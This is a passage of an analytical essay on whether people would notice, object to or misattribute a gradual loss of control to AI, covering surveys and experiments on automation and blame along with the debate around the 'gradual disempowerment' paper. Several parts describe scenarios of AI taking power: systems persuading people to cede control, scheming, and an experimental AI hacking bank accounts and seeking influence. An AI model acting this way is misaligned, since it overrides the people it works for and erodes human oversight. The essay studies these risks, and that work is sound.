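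Davidson finds the story coherent, and more convincing than he had expected, but he doubts that culture would change so much. He says cultures often change radically as older generations die, and he expects people in this future to live much longer, so those who remembered having more influence would still be there to talk about it. He also suggests that AI systems trained to be truthful where people can check may be truthful elsewhere, and that employees of AI companies would want honest systems for their own use. His notes include no test of the empirical claim about training, and employees who want honest systems for themselves may still be happy to sell flattering ones to other people.

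### Seeing the trap and walking in

Readers made a related objection when Kulveit and colleagues presented their paper on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. One argued that if AI systems report honestly, shareholders and legislators will still know what those systems bring about, even if they cannot follow every step, and can replace any system whose results are obviously bad. The same reader admitted that this argument depends on the systems being honest, and estimated a chance of perhaps 20% that AI able to replace humans would scheme against them. Ryan Greenblatt, another critic, argued that people could ask a trustworthy AI where a proposed way of running an institution would lead, and would choose something else if it predicted human disempowerment.

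David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper with Kulveit and others, acknowledged that it did not directly address Greenblatt's obvious objection. He replied that knowing about the problem may not be enough, because a company that keeps people in charge while its rivals do not may go bankrupt, and a country in an arms race may fear a similar fate. Duvenaud wrote that people might be fine if coordinating is easy, but that if it is hard, "we might walk into a trap with eyes wide open".

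Duvenaud illustrated this with monkeys who live in a valuable forest next to a city. Some of the monkeys have human advocates who sincerely represent them. The advocates can see that the city is growing at the monkeys' expense, but they slowly lose influence to people who spend all their time making money. Eventually even the monkeys with investments have to sell the forest, and then they go broke paying rent. Duvenaud was not certain human society would go this way. He thought it depended on whether collective problems become easier or harder to solve as everyone becomes smarter together.

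Other replies questioned whether leaders would ask, or care about the answer. One reader observed that Hugo Chávez could have consulted the world's best economists, who would have told him that price controls would hurt Venezuela, but that he imposed them anyway. One of the paper's authors suggested that a leader might accept a hundred years of wealth and power, knowing that his AI would take over afterward. That leader would have no grievance, because he would have noticed the loss of control and agreed to it.

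Jan Kulveit, the paper's first author, doubted that people at the top have as much freedom as the objection assumes. In the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he pointed out that officials still run much of Britain in the name of a king who has very little say. Another commenter replied that British kings did not lose their power subtly. They knew that others were taking it, and they objected. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II was deposed.

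A more troubling explanation from the discussion is that some kings and aristocrats read the work of brilliant commoners and became sincerely convinced that they ought to give up power. If AI systems wrote the most persuasive books and speeches, they might convince people to hand over control. One commenter thought this less likely than it sounds, arguing that the court of Louis XVI put up with Voltaire only because it had no one equally witty on its own side, while AI could supply good writing for every side.

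If Duvenaud is right, a society could keep handing decisions to machines although most of its members knew and hated what was happening.

### What people say out of earshot

An outsider could easily think such people were content. Lukes and Gaventa suspected that power can shape what people want, but James Scott thought that scholars were too quick to believe what subordinate people say in public. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance*, he distinguished the "public transcript", how people behave in front of those with power over them, from the "hidden transcript", what they say among themselves.

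Scott used the examples of slavery, serfdom and caste to argue that people at the bottom usually understand their position well. He largely rejected the claim that they come to believe it is just. He took more seriously the claim that they come to see it as inevitable, but he pointed out that even people who have known no other social order can imagine their own turned upside down, and often do so in their songs and folktales.

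His earlier book, *Weapons of the Weak* (1985), describes a more relevant case. Scott lived in a Malaysian rice-growing village in the late 1970s, after irrigation had made a second annual crop possible and raised many incomes. Then the larger farmers began hiring combine harvesters, and poor villagers lost much of their paid work. In private they called the rich stingy, and some crews of women tried to avoid planting rice for farmers who had hired the machines. Some people also secretly sabotaged combines. But there was no riot or movement, and a visitor who spoke only to the leading families might have concluded that everyone accepted the machines.

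Similarly, clerks in a benefits office might tell their manager that the new software works well, then enter false details to get the decision they think is right. A researcher using Scott's approach would look for these workarounds, and for jokes and deliberate mistakes, before concluding that the clerks were content.

Scott's argument has limits. People in his cases hid their views because speaking openly could get them fired or beaten. A comfortable person risks very little by telling a pollster that she dislikes AI, so her silence is better evidence that she does not mind. A clerk whose employer uses software to monitor his messages has more to fear from speaking openly. Scott also thought that hidden dissent needs places where subordinates can talk unobserved, and he allowed that people might truly internalize their subordination if they were isolated and closely watched. People who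 confided mainly in an AI assistant would not be that isolated, but they might have fewer places to talk unobserved than Scott's villagers did.

### Who would notice first

The people AI replaced would probably notice first. The loan officers in the bank example know how often they used to overturn a refusal and when they stopped. But each sees only one institution, and the bank can dismiss their warnings as complaints about lost jobs. The public would also notice that they could no longer reach a person who could change a decision. But they would have less reason to connect the bank with the hospital or the court.

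Officials and executives could make that connection more easily, since they can obtain records from many offices, but they may also have reasons to keep what they learn to themselves. In 1935, for example, the president of the American asbestos manufacturer Raybestos-Manhattan wrote to a lawyer at Johns-Manville that the less said about asbestos, the better off they were. The letter did not become public until litigation in the 1970s.

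Outside experts are freer to speak, and Jedlička notes that ideas can spread from small intellectual circles to the wider public. But he also observes that prominent AI researchers range from highly optimistic to highly pessimistic, and that their disagreement contributes to the public's mixed views.

Research on climate change suggests that expert warnings alone may do little to raise public concern. *Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change* (Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins, 2012) combined 74 American surveys from 2002 to 2010 into a measure of public concern and compared it with possible influences. Political leaders' statements and the state of the economy had the largest effects. Publishing scientific information had very little effect, and extreme weather had no detectable effect. The study covers only one country over nine years, and climate change was a more distant problem for most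 Americans than a refused loan would be. But it suggests that experts' knowledge of a loss of control would reach most people through politicians, if at all.

Politicians can also divide the public. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller argued that the people who follow politics most closely tend to adopt their leaders' view when leaders agree, and to split along party lines when leaders do. If one party said that AI had taken over the courts and the other said that the courts had never worked better, many citizens might decide which to believe by party loyalty. Only some of them would then have a grievance, even though software was deciding all their cases.

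## The case that people would object but blame the wrong cause

People can be right that something has gone wrong but mistaken about the cause. If AI systems gradually took over a town's hiring, lending and public services, few residents would describe their trouble as a loss of control. One might find that people no longer respected his trade, another might worry about her job, and both might complain to the council and get polite replies but no change. They would look for someone to blame and find familiar targets, such as a greedy employer, migrants, foreign competitors or corrupt politicians.

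Misattribution would occur if people felt a real harm from losing control to AI but blamed something else. Politicians could then respond to the grievance for years without changing the AI systems. The closest historical test is the automation of factories and offices. Machines replaced workers for decades while politicians argued mostly about trade and immigration.

### Blaming foreigners for what machines did

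Between 1987 and 2018, American manufacturers almost doubled their output while employing about 30% fewer people. Many economists attribute more of the lost jobs to technology than to trade. Yet when the American National Election Studies, a large national survey, asked in 2016 about the country's most important problem, only three of 3,650 answers mentioned automation or technology.

The same survey asked people to describe their work. Those descriptions can be matched with a widely used set of estimates, by the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne, of how easily computers could take over each occupation, on a scale from 0 to 1. Workers in more automatable jobs were more likely to want less immigration and to oppose free trade agreements. The pattern persisted after controls for education, income, party, nationalism, attitudes to other ethnic groups, local immigration and competition from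 imports. In a version weighted to represent the population, the coefficients with controls were 0.38 for immigration and 0.31 for trade. To convert these from log-odds into odds:

e^0.38 ≈ 1.46 and e^0.31 ≈ 1.36

Workers whose jobs a computer could do entirely had about 46% higher odds of giving a more restrictive answer on immigration, and about 36% higher odds on trade, than workers whose jobs no computer could do.

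The pattern was at least as strong among people such as teachers, firefighters and restaurant servers, whose work cannot be imported, which suggests that a justified fear of foreign competition does not fully explain it. Servers may still compete with immigrants for jobs, so the trade result is better evidence of misattribution than the immigration result.

The survey did not ask respondents who or what had taken their jobs, so it measures blame only indirectly. Frey and Osborne estimated future risk, and several studies find that people's own sense of that risk barely correlates with such estimates. A worker who feels safe from automation has no anxiety about it to blame on something else, though he may still feel insecure without knowing why. Some people who blame trade are right, because Chinese imports did eliminate jobs in some American towns.

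In *Winners and Losers* (2021), the political scientist Diana Mutz argues that people oppose trade less because of their own losses than because they fear their country or group is losing its standing. Party politics also matters. In Pew Research Center surveys, Democrats and Republicans viewed free trade agreements similarly favorably in 2014, but by 2017–2018 more than two-thirds of Democrats and barely one-third of Republicans viewed them favorably. Automation cannot have changed that much in three or four years, or threatened only one party's voters. Some of what looks like anger about automation misdirected at trade may therefore be loyalty to politicians who campaign against trade.

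People also seem to mind job losses less when machines cause them. In experiments that varied the cause of the losses, participants reacted less negatively to technology than to offshoring, outsourcing or temporary foreign workers. A politician who wants to anger voters has good reason to talk about foreigners even if he knows that machines caused most of the losses.

### When people learn about the machines

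Knowing too little about automation does not seem to be the only reason people blame foreigners. The political scientist Baobao Zhang told people about automation in three experimental studies. The information made their beliefs about the threat to American jobs more accurate, but it "did not decrease opposition to globalization" or increase support for policies to prepare workers for further automation, she reports in Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019). Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) adds that participants kept their views on trade and immigration even after seeing evidence that automation was by far the greater risk.

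Another survey experiment had a more encouraging result among people who said that robots or foreign competition had already displaced them. They were more likely than others to support nationalist policies when the cause of a job loss wasn't explained, but not when they knew the cause. The result may differ from Zhang's because these people had a job loss of their own to explain, while most of Zhang's participants were only learning about a national trend. Someone who has never blamed foreigners for losing his own job has no such mistake to correct, and his views on trade may have a different basis.

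Experiments also disagree about what worried workers want. *Workers' Responses to the Threat of Automation* (Naked Capitalism, 2023) reports that fear of automation leads workers to demand higher taxes and more redistribution, and to plan to join a union rather than learn new skills or change occupation. *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (Gallego, Kuo and colleagues, 2022) found little sign that worried people wanted more compensation. They wanted governments to slow technological change, although most people in the study viewed new workplace technology favorably. Both findings count against the idea that people can only turn their anger on outsiders, because workers who join a union confront the employer who buys the machines, and those who want to slow technological change object to the machines themselves.

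None of these studies asked workers who lost their jobs to generative AI whom they blamed, so they cannot show whether the older pattern still holds. It might not, because hardly anyone named automation as a national problem in 2016, but an employer who announces that AI will replace its call center tells the staff the cause. A company with falling sales may also falsely attribute layoffs to modernization, and workers who believe it will blame AI for job losses that AI did not cause.

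### Less outrage at an algorithm

Even people who correctly identify a machine as the cause may be less angry than if a person had done the same thing. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues tested this with a fictional technology company that hired almost no women. Some participants read that a human resources specialist had systematically given women lower ratings, and others read that a self-learning algorithm had. On a scale from 0 to 100, average outrage at the discrimination was 73 when a person was responsible and 61 when the algorithm was.

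The difference was not statistically significant in the first sample of 240 people, so the researchers registered a plan to enlarge it to about 800. They also repeated the comparison with 1,503 people in Britain and found a smaller gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The effect therefore seems real but modest, and people with an outrage score of 61 are far from indifferent.

Bigman and colleagues attribute the gap in outrage to perceived motive. Participants were less likely to think the algorithm disliked women or was sexist, with an average rating of 59 compared with 75 for the specialist, and the gap disappeared once the analysis accounted for this. In another experiment, participants learned who had written the software. When the programmers worked for a company that systematically underpaid women, outrage averaged 5.83 on a seven-point scale, almost the same as the 5.85 for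 a human discriminator. It fell to 4.96 when their company was founded and run by women and paid both sexes equally. This fits Gamson's view that indignation needs motivated human actors, and it suggests that a campaigner could raise anger about a machine by identifying the people behind it.

Making the machine itself seem human did not have the same effect. When Bigman and colleagues described an algorithm as having its own tastes and opinions, participants judged it more prejudiced but were no more outraged. Something about the description must have offset the effect of the perceived prejudice on outrage, but the experiment does not show what.

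Technical knowledge may not help either. Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies, those who said they knew more about AI showed a larger gap between their outrage at the human and their outrage at the algorithm. *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice* (2025) reports a separate experiment with 716 participants, in which explaining that algorithms learn from past human decisions made no difference to their views. Teaching the public how such systems work might therefore not make them angrier.

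The gap matters less if people direct their anger at the company. In one experiment, participants were angrier at a company that screened applicants by algorithm than at one that used a person (24 compared with 11), even before they learned of any discrimination. After they learned that women had lost out, the scores rose to 65 and 60, which was not a significant difference. Using an algorithm did not protect the company from anger, partly because people already disliked its use of one. But in another experiment, where participants compared two discriminating companies side by side, they judged the one with the algorithm slightly less harshly. Bigman and colleagues also found people less willing to hold a company legally liable when an algorithm had discriminated.

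Other researchers have found no gap, or the opposite one. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reported four studies with 1,252 participants, in which people attributed a more sexist motive to an algorithm than to a person who did the same thing. Bigman worked on both projects, so different assumptions between the two teams probably don't explain the conflict. Public knowledge of biased algorithms may have grown between the studies, or the scenarios may have differed in a way that affected the results.

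For government, the best evidence is a Dutch survey experiment with 2,483 participants. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) found that citizens held public bodies just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by an official. However, they held a public body more responsible when it had developed the algorithm itself than when an outside supplier had. An agency could therefore avoid some blame by buying its software, even though it would still choose how to use it.

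### Blaming the AI, the user or the developer

Newer AI systems can choose how to pursue a goal, which may make them look more like culprits. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told 50 people about a user who asked an AI system to make money. The system hacked bank accounts to do it, which the user had not requested. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants' average blame rating was 78 for the AI and 45 for the user.

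A larger experiment varied how much the AI decided for itself. When the user explicitly ordered the hacking, average blame for the user rose to 87, while the AI received 47. When the AI chose both the goal and the method because it wanted more influence over society, it received 73 and the user 49. The scores were almost the same when the AI chose only the method. People apparently blamed the AI more for making a choice than for following orders, but whether it was seeking power made little difference. That second distinction is at least as important to anyone worried about loss of control.

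Carro and Lagnado also found that participants saw the developer as an important cause when the story included one. Mentioning the developer reduced the causal role they assigned to the user, but not the one they assigned to the AI. These experiments do not repeat Bigman and colleagues' comparison of outrage. They also concern a single crime in which participants know exactly what each party did. A resident of the town would know much less, and the system refusing her loan might follow the bank's instructions perfectly.

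### The human who takes the impact

People can also blame a machine's failure on the person nearest to it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. She argues that the operator may protect the technology by absorbing the blame, so the public treats the machine as sound even if the operator had little control over what happened.

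One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because they thought it had too much water. No instrument in the control room directly showed the cooling water level, and a related gauge misled them. Managers had also put up with filters that kept clogging, and had told workers to test valves in a way that saved money. In a headline, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on "human error", meaning errors by the operators rather than by the designers or managers.

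Thirty years later, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic. A junior pilot raised the nose when he needed to lower it, and the plane stalled. At one point the nose was so high that the computer rejected the readings and stopped sounding the stall warning. Whenever the pilot lowered the nose, the warning came back, so the right action seemed to cause the problem. All 228 people on board died. News reports focused on the pilots' confusion and mentioned only later that Airbus already knew about the icing and had begun replacing the sensors.

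The operators in both accidents did make serious mistakes, so blaming them had some basis. The safety driver in a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 also made a serious mistake by looking down shortly before the crash. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. But federal investigators later found that the software had failed to recognize the pedestrian, and that Uber's system disabled the car's own automatic braking.

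The loan officer in the bank example could easily end up in this position. Customers meet him, and his signature is on the refusal, although he no longer checks the ranking and could not explain it. An angry applicant might demand that the bank fire him. If it did, it would lose the last employee who remembered how to judge a loan, and the software would keep running as before.

Elish expects operators to take the blame mainly in the immediate aftermath of a highly publicized accident. Technicians largely escaped blame for the Therac-25, a computerized radiation machine that gave massive overdoses to patients in six known accidents in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer, and patients sued the manufacturer. Elish points out that the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiry had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. A gradual loss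 of control might therefore leave more time for an accurate account, if someone investigates before the public has settled on a culprit.

### Blame that no court can use

Courts can make a company pay for a harm, but they cannot make an AI system pay, because it is not a legal person. If jurors blame the system anyway, its share of the blame has to go to someone else. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied who receives that share. They asked 199 American participants to act as jurors in invented cases, such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. The participants first divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI system. The researchers then told them that the system could not be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

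In the first round, 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI. When they had to reassign it, some of it went to the victim or the user instead of the company in 27% to 73% of the relevant judgments, depending on how the researchers calculated it. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, and blaming the user may be reasonable in some cases. But any blame placed on the victim can reduce their compensation. If a juror moves 5% of the fault from the AI to a victim who has lost $100,000, the victim can recover $95,000 under a rule that reduces compensation in proportion to fault. Under a stricter rule that some American states use, a victim with any fault recovers nothing.

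In the fake kidnapping, for example, a juror might fault the family for not checking that the call was real. Outside court, people could similarly recognize the AI's role but still blame the applicant, if they decided that no one can argue with a machine and that the applicant should have kept a better credit record.

### Is it a mistake to blame the company?

These experiments include companies and governments as possible targets for blame, but they do not settle whether blaming them is a mistake. There is a good case that it is not, since the bank chose the software, profits from it and could stop using it. A council that replaces its benefits officers with an automated system has also made a decision, and voters can reasonably hold it responsible for the results. Calling this misattribution because AI is the "real" cause would give the bank an excuse. Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions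 follows similar reasoning. In certain discrimination cases, it divides responsibility between a system's developers and those who deploy it, according to how much each was at fault.

However, competition may have left the bank little choice. If so, residents who blame only a greedy board would be right about who made the purchase but would not understand why every bank made the same one. They might replace the board and find that the new one signs the same contract. Blaming the deployer is therefore partly correct, but people would be wrong to conclude that a different bank or a more honest mayor would solve the problem.

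Whether misplaced blame leads to a remedy depends largely on what people ask for. If applicants demand that the bank let a qualified person review and overturn refusals, they will regain some control even if they misunderstand why the bank bought the software. A law requiring every lender to offer such a review would work better, because no bank could gain an advantage by not offering one. If applicants accept compensation instead, they will be better off but no more able to correct the next decision, like the workers who received injury payments instead of control over the shop floor.

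Some remedies would work even if people blamed the wrong cause. Unemployment insurance helps a laid-off machinist whether he lost his job to a robot or to a factory abroad. Opponents of a data center who care only about their electricity bills might also slow the growth of AI without intending to. But a tariff might bring back a factory without bringing back the jobs that its robots now do, and restricting immigration would not restore a town's control over its benefits software.

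Experts can sometimes correct the public's mistake. Newspapers blamed the operators for the accident at Three Mile Island. The presidential commission also emphasized the operators' errors, but its report recommended designing control rooms around the people who use them. The commission could examine the plant and question its managers. Residents of a town with automated courts and benefits would need investigators with similar access to the software and contracts, and their anger might not lead to such an inquiry if they blamed trade and demanded tariffs.

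## Whether slow change escapes notice

Real frogs get out of slowly heated water, unlike the frog in Kasirzadeh's boiling-frog scenario. *Why can you boil a frog without it jumping out to safety* (Baird, 2012) explains that a frog tries to escape once the water becomes uncomfortably hot, however slowly it warms. Gizmodo's *Frogs are not okay with being slowly boiled alive* describes how Victor Hutchison, a zoologist at the University of Oklahoma, put frogs in cold water and gradually heated it, and they jumped out when it got too warm.

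A few nineteenth-century experimenters reported that frogs stayed in water that was heated slowly enough. One warmed the water by 0.002°C per second and found the frog dead after two and a half hours. Even if they were right, we couldn't conclude anything about people from their results, because people can keep temperature records and ask their grandparents how things used to be. Most of the evidence on whether people actually make such comparisons comes from research on how they perceive changes in fish populations and weather.

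### Baselines that move

In 1995 the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly noticed that fisheries scientists tended to treat the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as normal. Their successors started with smaller stocks and treated those as normal. He called this shifting baseline syndrome. People tend to judge the present against recent experience, so they overlook slow change. In a later article for The Solutions Journal, Pauly applied the idea to society as well as nature, arguing that each generation judges change against the world it first saw and commonly ignores older baselines.

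Pauly's article was a short essay, but other researchers have since tested the idea. In 2005 Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues published interviews with 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California. The oldest named five times as many depleted species and four times as many depleted fishing sites as the youngest. Some older fishers may have exaggerated how good the past was, but the younger ones were unlikely to feel the loss of species they had never caught.

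The same could happen in the bank example. A loan officer hired after the software arrived has never seen a colleague overrule it, so she sees signing off on its ranking as the job. But this kind of forgetting happens only as new people replace old ones, which takes decades. If AI took over most lending in fifteen years, most adults would remember how banks used to work. They would fail to notice the change only if they forgot their own earlier experience or stopped thinking about it.

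People seem to adjust to changes in weather within a few years. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) analyzed 2.18 billion Twitter posts sent from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. It counted the posts that mentioned weather in each county each week, and compared the temperature with the 1981–1990 average for the same place and week.

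People posted more about the weather when it was unusual for the place and season. But if the same unusual cold had returned every year, they posted less about it, and after about five years they posted no more than usual. People seem to have judged the weather against what they had experienced two to eight years earlier, especially two to four years earlier. The effect faded even sooner for unusual heat, although that estimate is less precise.

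People's moods did not adjust. Moore and colleagues measured mood from the words in posts that did not mention weather, and found that extreme temperatures still made those posts more negative after five to ten years of exposure. People had stopped remarking on the weather, so in the terms of Felstiner and colleagues, they were still being injured but had become less likely to name the injury.

Moore and colleagues then applied the same rate of adjustment to high-emissions climate projections. In these projections, the United States warms greatly over the century, but 26% of years would still feel cooler than people were used to by then.

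This is good evidence that people stop commenting on a slow change, but weaker evidence that they are unaware of it. A person can stop posting about hot summers and still believe summers are getting hotter. In surveys by Yale and George Mason universities, roughly seven in ten Americans say global warming is happening, and many of them presumably learned this from scientists and the news. Moore and colleagues also limit their finding to average temperatures, and suggest that people may not get used to storms, floods and wildfires as easily.

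If people forgot how much influence they used to have, they would find that harder to look up than an old temperature, because nobody has kept comparable records of influence.

### How the speed of a loss affects what people see

A simple model shows why speed matters. Suppose that people's influence over the decisions that affect them falls from 100 to 0 at a steady rate, and that they compare the present only with five years ago. The five years come loosely from the weather study, and the other numbers are invented. The largest loss that people ever perceive is:

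over 30 years: 5 × (100 ÷ 30) ≈ 17 points

over 10 years: 5 × (100 ÷ 10) = 50 points

over 5 years: 5 × (100 ÷ 5) = 100 points

People lose all their influence in each case. But if they complain only about losses of more than 20 points, they will complain about a decline only if it takes less than 25 years. They would also complain in the 30-year case if they remembered further back and compared the present with eight years ago, because the perceived loss would rise from 17 points to 27.

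The model leaves out most of what could help people notice a slow loss. It has no records, such as a count of how many refusals the bank's officers overturned in 2020. It has no older people, such as a retired officer who could tell her granddaughter that customers used to come in and argue. It also has no visible thresholds. Influence might fall gradually, but people could still see that reversals had stopped altogether once the last employee with the authority to make them retired.

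Thresholds of that kind can make a slow trend much easier to notice. Grace Liu and colleagues tested this in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025) by showing participants one of two charts about a town. One chart gave the town's temperature each year, and the other showed only whether its lake had frozen. The underlying trend was equally strong in both. In experiments with 799 people, those who saw the lake chart thought climate change had affected the town more, by about 0.4 of a standard deviation, a moderate difference. They even thought the temperature had changed more than did people who saw the temperature chart.

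*Informing the Boiling Frog*, a summary of the research, also reports similar results with real lake and temperature records. A further experiment with 398 people suggests an explanation. When participants looked at a series of frozen and unfrozen winters, they tended to see a sudden shift, although the underlying change was gradual. When they looked at temperatures, they more readily attributed the trend to ordinary variation.

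A bank regulator could use this. Most people would not react to a report that officers had reversed 4.1% of refusals, down from 4.6% the year before. They might react to a chart of the past thirty years that showed "yes" for most years, when someone at their local branch had reversed a refusal, and "no" for the last six, when nobody had. However, participants in the experiments saw many years of data at once. The bank's customers would see the data that way only if someone had kept the records and chose to publish them in that form.

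### Wrongdoing in small steps

People might also tolerate misconduct that grows gradually. For years the best-known evidence was an experiment in *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009), in which 76 people acted as auditors. They saw photographs of a jar of pennies worth about $10, each with someone's estimate of the total. To approve an estimate, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was accurate to within 10%.

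Half of the participants saw the estimates stay near $10 for ten rounds and then jump to $14. The other half saw them rise by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14. In the last six rounds, both groups saw the same inflated estimates. The group that had seen a gradual rise approved 52% of them, compared with 24% in the group that had seen a jump.

Participants could have approved estimates they knew were wrong, though. They earned 4% of each estimate they approved, which is 56 cents on $14, and faced a one-in-ten chance of a check that would cost them $5, or 50 cents on average. Someone who noticed that an estimate was exaggerated could therefore still expect to gain slightly by approving it. Both groups had the same incentive, so it does not explain the difference between them.

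In a second experiment, Gino and Bazerman asked 74 people to make their own estimates after seeing the inflated ones. Those who had seen the estimates rise gradually guessed $11.14 on average, and those who had seen them jump guessed $10.23. If the results were reliable, they would suggest that small steps distorted people's judgment a little but did not convince them that the jar held $14.

The 2009 paper's results are probably not reliable. In February 2025 Max Bazerman, one of its co-authors, wrote that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, that it had not confirmed the original result, and that he no longer stood by the paper's claims. He wrote this on Many Co-Authors, a website where researchers who worked with Francesca Gino report on the data behind their joint papers. Other researchers had accused Gino of falsifying data in several studies,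 which she denies. The site also records that she was involved in collecting the data for all four of the paper's studies, and that Bazerman never had the raw data. It may still be true that people overlook wrongdoing when it happens in small steps, but this paper is no longer good evidence for it.

Small steps do not always lead people further into wrongdoing. *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* reports four experiments in which participants were more likely to commit a severe act of corruption when they could do so immediately than when they had first engaged in minor forms of it. The experiments tested what people do rather than what they notice in others, but they are a reason not to accept the slippery slope argument just because it sounds plausible.

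### When the idea of a problem changes

As a problem becomes rarer, people may start to count milder cases as examples of it. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), participants saw a long series of dots ranging from purple to blue and judged whether each one was blue. For some participants, the share of blue dots gradually fell from half to 6%, and they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple.

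The same thing happened with faces and with proposals for scientific studies. As threatening faces became rare, participants began to see neutral faces as threatening, and as unethical proposals became rare, they began to judge innocuous ones unethical. With the dots, neither warning participants about the effect nor paying them to be consistent prevented it.

If serious AI failures became rare, people might become indignant about smaller ones instead. A town that no longer saw wrongful arrests caused by software might be outraged by a mistaken parking fine. That possibility counts against Christiano's quiet scenario, in which officials fix every visible failure and the public gradually relaxes.

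But in a gradual loss of control, the problem becomes more common. When Levari and colleagues made blue dots more frequent, participants became less willing to call a dot blue. By analogy, people who faced decisions they couldn't challenge everywhere might stop seeing a refused loan as one of them. The finding therefore supports either prediction, depending on whether the failures people see are becoming rarer or more common. It also may not carry over from colored dots to the politics of a town.

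The effect also depends on feedback. Research on visual search mostly finds the opposite, that people miss more targets when targets are rare, as an airport screener might miss a knife after a thousand harmless bags. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) produced both results with similar dots. As blue dots became rare, participants became less willing to call an ambiguous dot blue if they were told after each answer whether they had been right, and more willing if they were not.

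Most citizens never find out whether a complaint about an automated decision was justified, so they seem closer to the participants who got no feedback. The bank's supervisors may be closer to the participants who did. If the software reports an error every time they wrongly overrule it, they may learn to overrule it less and so miss the rare case in which they should overrule it.

### Sudden grievances

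Research on protest also suggests that the speed of a change matters. In the 1970s many sociologists held that societies always contain plenty of discontent, and that protests depend mainly on whether people have the money and organization to act on it. Edward Walsh questioned this in a 1981 study of the communities around Three Mile Island. Nuclear power had attracted little local opposition before the accident, but within months residents had formed several protest groups. Walsh called their complaints "suddenly imposed grievances". They persisted into 1982, when voters in three nearby counties opposed restarting the plant's undamaged reactor by about two to one in a non-binding ballot.

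David Snow and colleagues argued in *Disrupting the "Quotidian"* (1998) that people are especially likely to protest when something disrupts their daily routines or the expectations they take for granted. Their examples include accidents, intrusions into places people consider their own, and threats to their livelihoods.

Under this theory, AI could take over a decision without provoking anyone if the routine around it stayed the same. A bank customer who used to fill in a form and wait a week for an answer still fills in a form, but now waits a minute. She has lost the chance that a sympathetic officer would make an exception, but her day is easier. The officer who loses his job would be more likely to protest, because his routine has been disrupted.

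Walsh and Snow both studied cases in which people had protested or might be expected to, so their work provides less evidence about how often sudden harms pass without protest. Suddenness makes a grievance more likely, but people have also protested against conditions that lasted for generations, as in the American civil rights movement.

A slow harm can also become public suddenly. At Love Canal, in Niagara Falls, New York, a chemical company buried about 20,000 tons of waste in the 1940s and early 1950s. Families later moved into houses beside the site, and for years some of them put up with bad smells and unexplained illnesses. Newspaper reports and official tests then identified the chemicals, and within months many residents learned the cause of an injury that had built up over decades. The state declared an emergency in August 1978, and residents organized to demand relocation.

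A gradual loss of control could come to light, as the pollution at Love Canal did, if an auditor or a journalist discovered that nobody at any bank in the country could reverse a refusal. It would also help if many people received the same bad news on one day, which contributed to the 2020 protests in Britain against exam grades set by an algorithm. But Love Canal's residents could point to chemicals in their basements, while people who learned that they had lost influence over their banks would still need to be persuaded that this influence was worth having.

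### Democracies that erode by statute

A country's loss of democracy is a closer comparison, because citizens lose influence rather than health or clean water. It can also happen quickly or slowly. On the night of December 3, 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law. Within hours, crowds gathered outside the National Assembly, and lawmakers got past the soldiers and voted to end it. Yoon lifted martial law before dawn, and the Assembly impeached him on December 14.

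Viktor Orbán won a two-thirds parliamentary majority in Hungary in 2010, and his government used it to pass a new constitution, rewrite the electoral rules, force many senior judges to retire and create a new media regulator. Each step had a legal justification, and some had precedents elsewhere in Europe. Orbán won the next three elections.

Hungarians did notice, however, and tens of thousands protested against the new constitution in January 2012. Even larger crowds marched in October 2014 against a proposed tax on internet use, and the government withdrew the proposal within days. A charge for each gigabyte was easy to understand and would have affected nearly everyone. The changes to the courts had more effect on who ruled the country, but they directly affected fewer people because most had no case before a judge.

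Opinion in Hungary also divided by party, as Zaller's account of public opinion would predict. In surveys, government supporters were much more satisfied with the country's democracy than government opponents were. Many of the people who stayed quiet had probably heard the accusations and rejected them.

Edoardo Grillo and Carlo Prato use a mathematical model in *Reference Points and Democratic Backsliding* (2023) to suggest why a leader might prefer to move gradually. In the model, citizens judge a leader against their expectations, and a leader who challenges a democratic norm lowers those expectations. If he then does less damage than people feared, they are pleasantly surprised and may support him more, even though most of them value democracy. For example, voters who expected a president to close the courts may feel relieved when he only packs them.

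An AI company could benefit in the same way if it announced that software would make all of a hospital's decisions and then settled for most of them. But the citizens in the model notice each violation and object to it. They mistakenly come to tolerate the erosion because they compare it with something worse.

Comparing South Korea and Hungary does not isolate the effect of speed, because many South Koreans remembered military rule and soldiers at a parliament are more alarming than a statute. Researchers could test speed more directly by describing the same final loss of rights to two groups. One group would read about a single decree, and the other about forty small laws passed over ten years. If the second group objected less even when it could see all forty laws together, forgetting could not explain the difference.

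### Whether AI is slow enough

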